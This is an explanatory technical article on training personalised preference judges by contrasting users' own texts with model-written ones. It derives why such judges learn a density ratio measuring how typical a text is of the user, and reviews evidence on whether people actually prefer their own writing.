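# Contrastive Training of Preference Judges Against User-Written Responses

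## What a preference judge is and what it is trained on

A preference judge is a model that scores or compares responses by how well they suit a particular person or group of people. Developers use these judges to evaluate language models, to pick the best of several drafts, and to supply the reward when they train a model further. One way to train a judge is to show it text a user has already written for some task alongside a language model's response to the same task, and reward it for scoring the user's text higher. This method is cheap and requires no labeling, but the judge may learn only how the user's prose differs from a machine's, rather than what the user likes.

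In *Latent Inter-User Difference Modeling for LLM Personalization* (2025), a language model has to write a customer's review of a film from the film's title and description, the customer's star rating and headline, and some of the customer's past reviews. In one data sample, an Amazon customer gives *Titanic* five stars under the headline "Actually lives up to the hype." The review begins by calling the film "one of those movies that could have been a major disaster", given the bad word of mouth about its production. Next to it is the same customer's four-star review of a Disney film. The model's review of *Titanic* may well read like the model-written review of *Aquaman* in *Measuring What Makes You Unique* (2025), which describes breathtaking visuals, uneven pacing and a villain without depth, and ends with a balanced verdict. That paper found that the generated review only partly matched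 the real one and missed the user's way of writing.

The judge receives the customer's past reviews and two reviews of *Titanic*, one by the customer and one by the model, and must pick the one that suits the customer better. Under the recipe above, the right answer is always the customer's own. Because the model was given the verdict, five stars and a headline, before writing, the two reviews will mostly agree on whether the film is any good. The judge therefore has to rely on which details each review includes and how they are worded.

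### Three forms of judge

The simplest preference judge is a scalar reward model, which takes a request and one response and outputs a number. To compare two responses, one scores each and sees which number is higher. Standard reward models have no input describing the user and are trained on the pooled judgments of many people, so the number represents a general notion of quality. Personalised versions add an input for the user. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) describes two of them. One compresses a few of the user's past choices into a vector that conditions the reward model, and the other treats each user as a weighted mix of a small set of typical preference profiles.

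A generative judge is a language model that writes out its reasoning and then its decision. It usually receives both responses at once, so its verdict can depend on which comes first, a weakness that scalar models lack. Testers therefore shuffle the order. *P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents an elaborate generative judge. Its input is the current request, a sample of earlier exchanges with the response the user preferred and the one they did not, and any preferences the user has stated explicitly, such as for concise answers. The model first writes a short persona of the user for this situation, then derives weighted criteria from the persona, then scores each candidate response against them.

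An older judge shows how hard the task is. In *Learning Personalized Alignment in Evaluating Open-ended Text Generation* (2023), a fine-tuned 13-billion-parameter model used three of an IMDb user's past reviews and a film's plot summary to predict the user's score for that film, from 1 to 10. Its predictions correlated with the real scores at 0.345, compared with 0.315 for GPT-4 and 0.301 for the average of the user's past scores. Knowing only how generously the user tends to score films was therefore enough to achieve most of the judge's correlation.

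The third form applies written rubrics, meaning yes-or-no criteria. Qiu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Aware Rubric Learning for Personalized Evaluation*, have one model write criteria from a user's history and a second model check a response against each of them. The score is the share of criteria that the response meets:

$$\text{score} = \frac{c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_m}{m}$$

Here $m$ is the number of rubrics, and $c_j$ is 1 when the response meets rubric $j$ and 0 otherwise, so a response that meets four of five rubrics scores 0.8. For the *Titanic* customer, one rubric might be "opens with the film's reputation". The *Titanic* review starts with the bad word of mouth, and the Disney review starts with the criticism the studio attracts whenever it tries something daring. The main advantage of rubrics is that anyone can read and check them. However, checking this one doesn't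 establish whether the customer wants such an opening in a review or just tends to write that way.

These forms overlap, since the P-GenRM judge also writes rubrics before giving a score. No form is clearly more accurate than the others. In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) had a language model answer 2,830 questions twice, once following criteria specific to the person who asked and once deliberately avoiding them. They then measured how often each judge gave the answer that followed the criteria a higher score. Guessing would give 50%. The best result in any of three topic areas was 75.94%, from the generative judge Gemini-3-Flash, and the best scalar model reached 74.95%. Reward models that the team fine-tuned for personalisation scored lower, between about 49% and 68%, but the data had only one question per user and the team had to adapt those methods to it.

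By default, the judges in this test saw no information about the user, because standard reward models perform poorly when a raw profile is added to their input. Ma and colleagues attribute the judges' above-chance scores to overlap between personal criteria and what people want in general. Their human ratings suggest that the judges could also have relied on general quality, since annotators rated the chosen answers 4.89 to 4.97 out of 5 for helpfulness and the rejected ones 4.30 to 4.55. Gemini-3-Flash may also have had an advantage as a judge because it wrote both answers in every pair.

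### Choices between responses

Each record in ordinary preference data contains a request, two responses to it, and a person's choice between them. Chatbot Arena, a public site, collected such choices from users who did not know which models they were comparing. In PRISM, a dataset focused on values and controversial opinions, participants from many countries rated several responses on a scale from 1 to 100, and researchers turn the ratings into pairs.

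This works well for a judge of general quality, because developers can pool thousands to hundreds of thousands of comparisons. One person supplies very few, usually 5 to 15 pairs according to Ryan and colleagues. Even after they dropped everyone with fewer than five, the median Chatbot Arena user in their benchmark had 7 pairs and the median PRISM user had 22. They also point out that votes come without reasons, a problem that more data would only partly solve. A user who picked the left-hand response may have liked its opinions, its recommendations, or just its brevity. On the Chatbot Arena part of the benchmark, which they had filtered to pairs on which existing judges disagree, a 70-billion-parameter model with no information about the user correctly predicted 56.7% of choices. Adding worked examples from the user's own past choices raised this to 62.0%, though each figure has a margin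 of error of about four points.

### The user's own text as the better response

Users leave behind much more writing than votes, and much of the work on personalised writing uses one of two public benchmarks that collect it. *LaMP* (Salemi, Mysore and colleagues, 2023) has seven short tasks. Three are classification tasks: predicting which paper a researcher will cite, which tag a user will give a film, and how many stars a reviewer will award. In the other four, a model writes a news headline, the title of a scholarly paper, an email subject line or a tweet as a particular author would. *LongLaMP* (Kumar, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to longer texts: emails, scientific abstracts, Amazon product reviews and Reddit posts. Every entry in either benchmark has an input, a target and a profile. In the writing tasks, the target is what the user wrote, and the profile holds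 the user's other texts. Both benchmarks have two splits, one that tests on users absent from training and one that tests on later texts by known users.

LongLaMP's profiles contain, on average, about 34 other reviews for each reviewer, 86 messages for each email author and 120 papers for each researcher. The review task has nearly 15,000 training examples when the data is split by user.

To turn such a record into preference data, a developer adds a model's response to the same input and labels the user's text as preferred. In *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback*, Shaikh, Lam and colleagues (2024) take fewer than ten texts from a user and explicitly assume that each is preferable to anything the model produces at any stage of its training. They train the writing model directly on these pairs, without a separate judge, but a judge can be trained on the same pairs. Bu, Jung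 and colleagues (2025) take a similar approach in *Personalized LLM Decoding via Contrasting Personal Preference*. They use model responses as the negatives because a user's history contains no examples of what the user would not write, and borrowing other users' texts raises privacy problems. *PersRM-R1* (2025) applies the idea to a reward model, using a language model to generate the contrasting responses from a few of the user's texts.

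Unlike ordinary preference data, these training pairs don't record a choice. Nobody asked the customer which of the two *Titanic* reviews they preferred. The label records only who wrote each text, so a developer has to assume that users prefer their own writing. Shaikh and colleagues justify this by defining the user as an expert whose writing earns the highest reward on average, as judged by the user. That definition allows exceptions, such as a hurried email whose author would have preferred the model's draft, but the training pairs always mark the user's text as the winner. The pairs also differ from ordinary preference data in who wrote the responses. Models normally write both, but here a person wrote every winner and a model wrote every loser, so the judge could use any sign of machine text as a shortcut.

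People accept these risks partly because asking outsiders also has a flaw. An annotator can say whether a review is clear or accurate, but doesn't know what a stranger would have wanted from it. Salemi, Killingback and Zamani (2025), in *ExPerT*, argue that only the author of a request can reliably assess a personalised answer, and that bringing the same people back for study after study is infeasible. *Personalized Generation In Large Model Era* (2025), a survey of the field, takes the same view. There is some evidence that outsiders understand strangers poorly. In *Automated Evaluation of Personalized Text Generation using Large Language Models* (2023), trained annotators who had to tell a user's text from a model's imitation were right about 70% of the time, while a language model was right about 90% of the time. That task tested authorship, not preference, so the 90% is also a warning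 that a judge can get very good at recognising the user's text without knowing what the user likes.

### References in judging and in training

The oldest way to use a user's text is to treat it as the correct answer. Kumar and colleagues score a model's output by its word overlap with what the user wrote. ROUGE-1 counts shared words, ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts (gaps allowed), and METEOR also gives credit for synonyms and shared word stems. But many different reviews of *Titanic* would have suited the customer, who wrote only one of them. If the customer wrote mostly about the romance, a review that focused on the sinking would lose points for using different words, even if the customer would have liked it. A bland text would gain points if it happened to reuse common film vocabulary.

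The scores are also low and close together. When Kumar and colleagues added the user's past reviews to LLaMA-2's prompt, ROUGE-L on review writing rose from 0.135 to 0.137. On the same kind of task, Bu and colleagues' method reached 0.146, against 0.126 for the untuned model it started from. It is hard to know what difference a user would notice. Earlier research had found that word-overlap metrics often miss finer similarities between texts, especially long ones, so *Reasoning-Enhanced Self-Training for Long-Form Personalized Text Generation* (2025) uses a language model as evaluator instead of ROUGE. But *PrefReward* (2026) still reports ROUGE and METEOR for review writing.

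Using a language model instead of word overlap makes the comparison less strict, but candidates are still scored against the user's own response. In *MIRROR* (2026), for instance, a model extracts content points and style features from both texts and matches them. Half the final score comes from content overlap and half from a style rating out of ten. A candidate can use its own words, but it still loses marks for making different points. This kind of evaluation is reference-based, so it only works if the user has already done the task.

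Reference-free judging drops that requirement. The judge scores the candidate using the task and some evidence about the user, such as past texts or a stated profile. *PREF* (2025) argues for this on practical grounds, since nobody can collect fresh ratings from users every time a system changes. It also suits writing assistants, because a user who asks for a review has generally not written one yet.

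A judge that needs no reference in use can still depend on references in training, as the rubric system of Qiu and colleagues does. During training, the system compares the user's real text for a task with several model outputs, and the rubric writer gets more reward the further its rubrics score the user's text above those outputs. On a new task there is no such text, and the judge has only rubrics drawn from the user's history. Any mistaken assumption about the user's text during training therefore carries over to new tasks, where there is no user-written response to check it against.

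### How the training works

Supervised fine-tuning is the simplest way to train a model on a person's text. The developer gives the model an input and the text the user wrote in response, then adjusts the model's parameters to make each successive word of that text more probable. This teaches the model to reproduce examples but, unlike contrastive training, does not directly mark any other response as worse.

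Reinforcement learning trains a model without example responses to copy. The model, called the policy, produces a response. A reward model or a fixed rule scores it, and the update makes high-scoring responses more likely. Developers usually also penalize the policy for drifting far from the starting model.

Group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, is a form of reinforcement learning common in this literature. For each input the model produces a group of outputs, and the algorithm rewards each one relative to the rest of its group:

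$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{\sigma_R}$$

$R_i$ is the reward of output $i$, and $\bar{R}$ and $\sigma_R$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Suppose four outputs have rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6. The mean is 0.4, so the best output has an advantage of about +1.4, the worst has about −1.4 and the middle two have zero. Training then makes the best output more probable and the worst less probable. Because the group's mean reward serves as the baseline, the developer does not have to train a second network to predict the expected reward.

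Judges that write text can learn by the same methods as models that write reviews. Zhang and colleagues first fine-tune their judge on worked examples of evaluation, then apply GRPO. One part of the reward is for scoring the user's chosen response above the rejected one, and another is for reasoning that covers the user's stated preferences. Qiu and colleagues apply GRPO to the model that writes the rubrics, so the outputs in each group are competing sets of criteria for one user. Once the judge is trained, a developer can run GRPO on a separate policy that writes reviews, using the judge's score as the reward.

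## What the discriminative objective learns

A preference judge learns through a discriminative objective, a loss that falls as the judge gets better at telling user-written responses from model-written ones. The two common losses are binary cross-entropy, which trains the judge to classify one response at a time, and the Bradley-Terry loss, which trains it to compare two. Given enough data and a flexible enough model, both lead to essentially the same score.

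### Classifying one text at a time

Let $x$ be a task, such as writing a five-star review of *Titanic*, and $y$ a response to it. The user writes $y$ with probability $p(y|x)$, and the model that supplies the negatives writes it with probability $q(y|x)$. The judge outputs $D(x,y)$, a number between 0 and 1 that estimates the chance that the user wrote $y$. If the training data contain equal numbers of user and model texts, the cross-entropy loss is

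$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\big[\log D(x,y)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\big[\log\big(1 - D(x,y)\big)\big]$$

The first average is over user texts and the second is over negatives. The loss on a user text is 0.11 if the judge scores it 0.9 and 2.30 if the judge scores it 0.1. For a negative, the two losses are reversed.

To find the lowest possible loss, take a single text $y$. It contributes $-p\log D - q\log(1-D)$, and setting the derivative with respect to $D$ to zero gives $p/D = q/(1-D)$. The best discriminator is therefore

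$$D^*(x,y) = \frac{p(y|x)}{p(y|x) + q(y|x)}$$

This result comes from *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014), in which one network generates imitations of the training data while a second, the discriminator, learns to detect them.

Most judges first compute an unbounded score $s$ and then convert it to a probability with the logistic function $\sigma(s) = 1/(1+e^{-s})$. Solving $\sigma(s) = p/(p+q)$ gives

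$$s^*(x,y) = \log\frac{p(y|x)}{q(y|x)}$$

The score is the logarithm of the density ratio. It is 0 for a text that the user and the model are equally likely to write, and log 4, or about 1.39, for a text that the user is four times as likely as the model to write. *Inverse-RLignment* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2024) uses this score directly as the reward for training language models from example responses.

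### Comparing two texts

Reward models more often learn from pairs. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives the usual loss from the Bradley-Terry model, which gives every response a hidden strength $r$ and treats people's choices as noisy evidence of it:

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

The loss for one pair is $-\log \sigma(m)$, where the margin $m$ is the winner's score minus the loser's. The loss is 0.69 at a margin of 0, 0.13 at a margin of 2, and 2.13 at a margin of −2.

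When people choose between responses, $r$ estimates how good they find each one. When a user's text always wins, $r$ estimates something else. Take two possible reviews of *Titanic*, $a$ and $b$. The customer writes $a$ and the model writes $b$ with probability $p(a)q(b)$, and the opposite happens with probability $p(b)q(a)$. Whenever these two reviews form a training pair, $a$ is therefore the winner in this share of cases:

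$$\frac{p(a)\,q(b)}{p(a)\,q(b) + p(b)\,q(a)} = \sigma\!\left(\log\frac{p(a)}{q(a)} - \log\frac{p(b)}{q(b)}\right)$$

The right-hand side already has the Bradley-Terry form. The loss is lowest when the judge's probabilities match these shares for every pair, which requires

$$r^*(x,y) = \log\frac{p(y|x)}{q(y|x)} + c(x)$$

The constant $c(x)$ is the same for all responses to one task, so it cancels out of every margin. Because $c(x)$ can vary between tasks, scores from different tasks are not comparable. A review of *Titanic* with a score of 2 does not necessarily suit the customer better than a review of a Disney film with a score of 1.

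*Noise Contrastive Estimation and Negative Sampling for Conditional Models* (Ma and Collins, 2018) proved that the ranking loss recovers the right distribution even with one negative per example and a different constant for every input. The classification loss does so only if the score is flexible enough to absorb those constants. The paper draws negatives from a distribution that does not depend on the input, but the argument above applies to each task separately and does not need that assumption.

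The density ratio also makes the judge depend on which model wrote the negatives, so switching models changes the judge even if the user's tastes stay the same. Ordinary preference data can have a similar problem. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that if the Bradley-Terry model cannot fit people's preferences exactly, the best-fitting reward changes with the mix of responses in the training data. With user-versus-model pairs, the dependence remains even when the fit is perfect, because $q$ is part of the ratio the judge learns.

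### Typical of the user, valued by the user

A text scores high when it is typical of the user and untypical of the model. The formula has no term for how much the user would enjoy or approve of the text.

Suppose contractions such as "it's" appear in 80% of a customer's reviews and 20% of the model's, while a remark on the film's pacing appears in 60% of the customer's and 50% of the model's. Assume also that the two features are independent within each group, so that their log ratios add up. A contraction then raises the score by log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39, and a remark on pacing raises it by log(0.6/0.5) = 0.18. The judge gives contractions more than seven times as much weight. There are four possible kinds of review:

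| Contractions | Remark on pacing | Share of user texts | Share of model texts | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 48% | 10% | 1.57 |
| Yes | No | 32% | 10% | 1.16 |
| No | Yes | 12% | 40% | −1.20 |
| No | No | 8% | 40% | −1.61 |

Even if the customer cares a great deal about pacing and has never noticed a contraction, the judge gives a review with contractions and no mention of pacing a 91% chance of beating one that discusses pacing in formal English. The judge's scores are optimal for the objective, so more data of the same kind would not change them.

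This judge would also be almost as accurate if it ignored pacing. Contractions alone decide whether the score is positive or negative in all four rows, so the judge classifies 80% of single texts correctly with or without pacing. When the judge compares pairs, pacing only breaks ties, which raises accuracy from 80% to 81.6%.

Features that both sides share get no weight. The customer may hate reviews that give away the ending, but if neither the customer nor the model ever writes one, the training data contain none, and the objective doesn't determine what score a spoiler should get. In real text, features also tend to occur together, so contractions might go with short sentences and the first person. The judge would then weigh the whole combination, and the score would no longer be the sum of separate log ratios, but it would still measure typicality.

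There is one condition under which the density ratio does measure value. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), or DPO, starts from a policy that maximises a reward while paying a penalty for moving away from a reference model. Let $p^*(y|x)$ be the probability that the best such policy gives to a response, and $q_0(y|x)$ the probability under the reference model. The reward then satisfies

$$\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta} = \log\frac{p^*(y|x)}{q_0(y|x)} + k(x)$$

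Here $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $k(x)$ depends only on the task. The formula has the same form as the judge's optimum. If the customer were such a policy, with the negative-writing model as the reference, the judge's score would measure what the customer values. The customer would then write as if they started with the model's habits and made each possible review more or less frequent according to how much they liked it. Under that assumption, using contractions four times as often as the model would indicate a strong liking for contractions. But the customer may just type that way out of habit. The formula gives a condition under which the score would measure preference, but it is not evidence that people meet that condition.

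The objective is better suited to its original purpose, imitation. Goodfellow and colleagues wanted a generator whose output matched the training data, so they needed a signal of what was typical of that data. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, applied the idea to behaviour. Their discriminator separates an expert's actions from a learner's, and its output is used to train the learner to act as the expert does in simulated control tasks. If the generator succeeds completely, the best discriminator outputs 1/2 for everything, which would make it useless for ranking.

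Researchers have since used the same approach to obtain rewards for language models. The 2025 survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* argues that demonstrations can offer richer supervision than comparisons, particularly for personalised or open-ended tasks. Sun and van der Schaar agree that demonstrations are useful but warn that, because a person or a stronger model wrote them, the discriminator may rely on verb choice or formatting and ignore the qualities the developer cares about. They therefore prefer positives written by a model fine-tuned on the demonstrations, since that model is more similar to the one that writes the negatives.

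### The boundary and the pairs near it

The decision boundary is the set of texts with a score of 0, which the user and the model are equally likely to write. "Sharpening" the boundary, a term often used in papers in this area, can mean two things.

Multiplying the margin between two scores by a constant before applying the logistic function makes the judge's preferences steeper. With a factor of ten, a margin of 0.2 gives an 88% chance of winning instead of 55%. Qiu and colleagues include such a factor in their objective, which multiplies together the chances that the user's text beats each of several negatives. Scaling changes how much each pair counts in training, but not the order of two responses whose scores are already fixed.

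The other meaning is accuracy about where the boundary lies, and this requires training examples close to it. The derivative of the Bradley-Terry loss shows why:

$$\frac{d}{dm}\big[-\log\sigma(m)\big] = -\sigma(-m)$$

The size of this derivative is 0.5 at a margin of 0, 0.12 at a margin of 2, and 0.007 at a margin of 5. A pair that the judge already separates by a margin of 5 therefore has about one seventy-fifth of the influence of a pair that it cannot separate. Near negatives, meaning model texts that resemble the user's, produce small margins and so continue to influence training. They also change what the judge learns. If the model in the example used contractions in 80% of its reviews, contractions would have no weight and the judge could learn only from pacing.

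A classifier trained on easy negatives can stop learning. *Classification Diffusion Models* (2024) describes this for classifiers that separate images from random noise. Such a classifier can become very accurate without learning anything meaningful about images, and its weights then practically stop changing.

Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020), in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*, call the underlying problem a density chasm. They drew 10,000 samples from each of two bell curves, one a million times as wide as the other, and trained a classifier with a single adjustable parameter to tell them apart. The classifier could express the true density ratio exactly, but the parameter value with the lowest loss on these samples gave an estimate far from it. The number of samples had to grow exponentially for the error to fall linearly. In their experiments, the problem appeared when the average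 log density ratio over samples from $p$ exceeded about 20.

A text can easily cross that threshold because log ratios add up from word to word. A 200-word review crosses it if each word is on average 10% more probable for the user than for the model. Rhodes and colleagues did not test preference judges, and a judge can rank responses correctly without an accurate ratio. Still, their result is a reason to doubt that high accuracy on user-versus-model pairs means a judge has estimated the ratio well.

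Rhodes and colleagues create intermediate datasets that change gradually from one class into the other, train a classifier on each neighbouring pair, and multiply the resulting ratios. *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy* (2023) objects that each classifier trains on intermediate samples but has to score samples from the original distributions, where its estimates can fail. Rhodes and colleagues noticed the same mismatch but did not find it harmful in their experiments. If the objection carries over to text, a judge trained only on near negatives might give unreliable scores to plainly generic drafts.

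If one feature perfectly separates the customer's reviews from the model's, the judge may learn little else. Suppose the customer uses contractions in every review and the model never does. A judge that only checks for contractions makes no mistakes, and it can push the loss towards zero by giving them more and more weight. The gradient then shrinks before the judge has learned anything about pacing. When the developer later uses the judge to choose among the model's drafts, none contains a contraction, so they all score the same on the only feature the judge has learned well. Their ranking depends on whatever else the judge happened to learn.

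A judge trained to tell user-written responses from model drafts may still rank model drafts poorly, and the training data would not correct this because no training pair contains two model drafts. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) reports such a gap. Its discriminators scored a random demonstration above a random model response 83% of the time for one audience and 91% for another. But when the same scores were used to pick the best of 16 model responses, that response beat a random one in only 58.2% of decided comparisons.

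### CoPe: a ratio between two language models

A developer can also compute a density ratio without a classifier. Language models assign a probability to every possible next word, so one can fine-tune a copy of a model on the user's texts and compare its probabilities with the original's. Bu and colleagues do this in their method, CoPe. Their base model has already learned the task from other users. The personalised model adds a small set of parameters fitted to one user's texts. Suppose that, given the words so far, a possible next word has probability $u$ under the personalised model and $b$ under the base model. Its reward is

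$$R = \log u - \alpha \log b$$

The parameter $\alpha$ sets the weight given to the base model. At $\alpha = 1$, these rewards sum over a whole text to the log density ratio, with the personalised model's distribution used in place of the user's.

At each step of writing, CoPe picks the word with the highest value of this reward. Suppose the personalised model gives "is" a probability of 0.4 and "isn't" 0.3, while the base model gives them 0.6 and 0.1. Ordinary decoding would choose "is", and so would CoPe at $\alpha = 0.1$, the setting for long texts. At $\alpha = 0.3$, the setting for headlines and titles, CoPe would choose "isn't" because the base model rarely chooses it. To exclude words that score well only because they are rare, CoPe considers only those with at least a tenth of the top word's probability under the personalised model.

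Bu and colleagues also use the same reward to select negatives for an extra round of training. For each of the user's texts, they draw three responses from the task-trained model and keep the one with the lowest total reward, which is the least like the user. They then apply the DPO loss, which is the Bradley-Terry loss with a log ratio between two models in place of a separate reward. Contrary to the argument for near negatives, this selects the widest margin of the three and therefore the weakest gradient. The extra training still raised ROUGE-L on scientific abstracts from 0.218 to 0.230. The new decoding alone gave 0.232, and both together gave 0.239. On news headlines, the total gain was only from 0.181 to 0.184.

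Bu and colleagues justify the reward with the DPO formula. They acknowledge training the personalised model without the formula's penalty for moving away from the base model, but argue that freezing the original parameters has a similar effect. Even if it does, the formula also requires the personalised model to be the best policy for the user's reward. This model learned to reproduce the user's texts, so its ratio to the base model measures what the user tends to write. The ROUGE scores don't show whether users would like the results.

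One test by Bu and colleagues supports the density-ratio account. On headlines, CoPe did worst when the base was the original model, with no training on the task. They suggest that a task-trained base helps cancel out features that are not personal. Without that training, the ratio would also reward anything typical of headlines.

### POLAR: a candidate and a reference

*Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) starts from the same formula but trains a reward model called POLAR, which scores a candidate by comparing it with a reference response to the same prompt. The first stage of training needs no human preferences. The team collected responses from a large pool of language models and grouped them in threes, two from one model and one from another. One of the two responses from the same model serves as the reference, and the Bradley-Terry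 loss trains POLAR to score the other above the response from the different model.

By the derivation above, the best possible score is again a log ratio, up to a constant for each prompt and reference. It measures how much more likely the candidate is to come from the model that wrote the reference than from another model in the pool, so at this point POLAR has learned to recognise authorship.

POLAR first uses human preferences in its second stage. People rank three responses from the same model, so differences in authorship cannot explain the ranking. The best response becomes the reference, and POLAR learns to score the second-best above the worst.

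Dou and colleagues tested POLAR on similar triples. On creative writing, the 7-billion-parameter version ranked the second-best response above the third-best in 85.5% of cases, compared with 57.9% for conventional reward models. The conventional models were trained without references, but the team tested them with and without one and reported the better result.

The team also used the judges to train a language model, InternLM3-8B, whose average score on 20 benchmarks was 56.5 before this training. A conventional reward model trained on the same human rankings raised the score to 59.7. Adding references raised it to 60.8, and adding the authorship stage as well raised it to 63.2. Fine-tuning the language model directly on the references left the score almost unchanged, at 56.4. Learning to recognise authorship thus made the judge more useful, but only in combination with human rankings and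 a good reference to compare against.

These experiments concern general quality, including mathematics and coding, rather than one person's taste. To score drafts for the *Titanic* customer, POLAR would need a review of *Titanic* that already suited them. The customer's reviews of other films would not match its training, in which all three responses answer the same prompt.

### Con-J: good and bad judgments

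Ye, Li and colleagues (2024) train *Con-J*, the generative judge in *Beyond Scalar Reward Model*, by contrasting judgments. They start with ordinary preference pairs labeled by humans. For each pair, a language model writes eight judgments, each with a rationale and a verdict, and Ye and colleagues match judgments that reach the correct verdict with judgments that do not. Because all eight verdicts may agree, they also prompt the model twice more, once with a correct hint about which answer is better and once with an incorrect one. DPO then makes the correct judgments more likely and the incorrect ones less likely.

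On a text-creation dataset, Con-J's accuracy depended heavily on contrastive training. Con-J predicted 72.4% of human preferences, compared with 69.4% for a scalar reward model trained on the same data. A version that only imitated correct judgments reached 54.6%, barely above the untrained model's 53.6%. Ye and colleagues explain this with two example judgments. "Answer 1 has logical errors, so the better answer is 2" can be correct for one pair, and the same sentence with the numbers swapped can be correct for another. A model that imitates both may learn their shared phrasing without learning to check for errors.

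Con-J was also more accurate than the scalar model after training on data with misleading style. Ye and colleagues rewrote part of a mathematics dataset so that good and bad answers differed in format, or padded good answers with repetition, and then reversed the pattern in a test set. Con-J's rationales made a significant difference once the biased share of the training data exceeded 20% for format and about a third for length.

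A rationale does not always show why the judge chose an answer. As Con-J's verdicts became more accurate, they matched its stated reasons less often. In one arithmetic problem, it chose the right answer but commented on the presentation rather than the calculation error in the other answer.

The same model writes both the good and the bad judgments, so Con-J cannot separate them by signs of human or machine authorship. The responses being judged, however, can differ in those signs. If a developer trained Con-J on pairs of user-written and model-written responses, with the user's text as the correct choice, a judgment that chose it because it contained contractions would count as a good example, and training would make such judgments more likely.

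## Whether a user's writing shows the user's preferences

A judge trained on pairs of user-written and model-written responses scores how typical a text is of the user. A developer who treats those scores as preferences must therefore assume that users would choose their own text over the model's. This assumption is reasonable for some tasks and doubtful for others, and several recent studies have tested a similar one by asking people to choose.

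### Why a user's text might show preferences

People write as they see fit. The *Titanic* customer could have opened the review differently but chose to start with the bad word of mouth. No researcher was watching, and the customer had no reason to guess what an annotation guideline required. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar argument about people who correct a model's drafts. They need the result for themselves, so their corrections should be of reasonable quality, whereas developers have to pay annotators and check their work.

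A text also contains detail that a vote leaves out, such as its length, what the user mentions first and what they skip. Users could put some of this in a prompt, but Misra and colleagues point out that they may not list all their preferences and may not even be aware of them. Someone who always puts the complaint before the praise might never think to ask for that. A single text is probably not enough to show a user's preferences, though. Qiu and colleagues gave their rubric writer different numbers of the user's past reviews, and its rubrics favoured the user's real review over model output only when it had five or more.

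The best evidence that these texts show preferences comes from a user study by Shaikh and colleagues. Sixteen people edited GPT-4's drafts of emails, and the researchers trained a model to prefer the finished emails to its own output. The model's win rate was 23.9 percentage points higher than that of a model given examples in its prompt, and 27.9 points higher than that of a model following prompts the participants had written. The edited emails therefore seem to have contained something that the participants' instructions did not. Learning from them also took about a tenth as much data as learning from choices between pairs. However, these participants were changing a draft written by a machine, while the *Titanic* customer had not seen one.

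### Writers and readers

People's writing is limited by their time and skill, so it may not match what they like to read. A customer who typed a short review on a phone might have preferred a fuller one. They may also enjoy critics who write better than they can. If the model wrote like those critics, the judge would learn to give lower scores to writing the customer enjoys.

Even a skilled writer with plenty of time wants different things from a text when reading than when writing. A user might write reviews to argue with other fans but read them to decide what to watch. A researcher may fill an abstract with qualifications to satisfy referees, then skim other people's abstracts for the main number. A developer could deal with haste by using only the user's most careful texts as positive examples, but this would not help with the gap between what someone writes and what they like to read,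 because careful texts are still evidence about the user as a writer.

How much this matters depends on the task. In user simulation, a model has to produce what a particular person would say, so the person's real text is close to the target by definition. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) rewards a simulator when a judge finds its response hard to distinguish from the real user's. A judge that recognises only authorship is adequate for that purpose, and the simulator should make typos if the user does.

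Ghostwriting is similar because the text goes out under the user's name, and readers may know how the user sounds. But a user who asks for help with an email may want it to sound like their best writing. Their past emails show the voice to keep but are weaker evidence of what they would like improved.

The evidence is weakest when the user asks a question. People usually ask because they don't have the answer, so they haven't written a response to put in the pair. The developer has to use the user's other writing, which shows how they write but may show little about how they like to be answered. For example, a programmer who posts one-line messages on a forum may want a step-by-step explanation from an assistant.

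### People's choices between human and model text

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI found that labelers can prefer a model's summaries to the human-written ones in a dataset. They used Reddit posts with the posters' own short summaries, and trained some models to imitate those summaries and others to maximise a reward model fitted to hired labelers' choices. Labelers preferred the summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on choices to the posters' own 61% of the time, compared with 43% for an imitation model about ten times its size. After the researchers controlled for summary length, labelers still preferred the summaries from a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on choices about 65% of the time.

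One post shows how a user's own text can fall short. A 20-year-old man writes that he is about to go on his first ever date, although he had a girlfriend for three years. His summary begins "First date after 3 years in a relationship", which a stranger would probably misunderstand. The model's summary says it is his first ever date and he will be cycling to the beach. But the labelers judged how well each summary served someone who could not read the post, whereas the man had no such reader in mind, and nobody asked him which summary he preferred.

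Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked writers which version of a text they preferred, in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*. In their main study, 1,501 British adults each considered three political proposals. For each proposal, participants rated their agreement, listed reasons and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote a paragraph from one of these inputs, and participants could edit it until it reflected their opinion. Finally, participants chose the version they would rather use to explain their opinion to someone.

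Writers strictly preferred the AI paragraph in 63.0% of 4,503 cases and their own in 15.7%, with no preference in the rest. They had edited the AI paragraph only 23% of the time, usually lightly, so in most cases they were choosing the model's own wording. If a developer had turned these cases into training pairs and labeled the writer's paragraph as the winner, the label would have been wrong in four out of five pairs where the writer had a preference. The writers had already written their own version, so convenience doesn't explain the result. When they preferred the AI paragraph, they said just over half the time that it reflected their opinion better.

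These paragraphs were low-stakes writing for a study, and people may care more about their own words in a letter to a friend. The model also had the writer's rating, reasons or full paragraph, and would presumably have done worse if it had to guess the writer's opinion.

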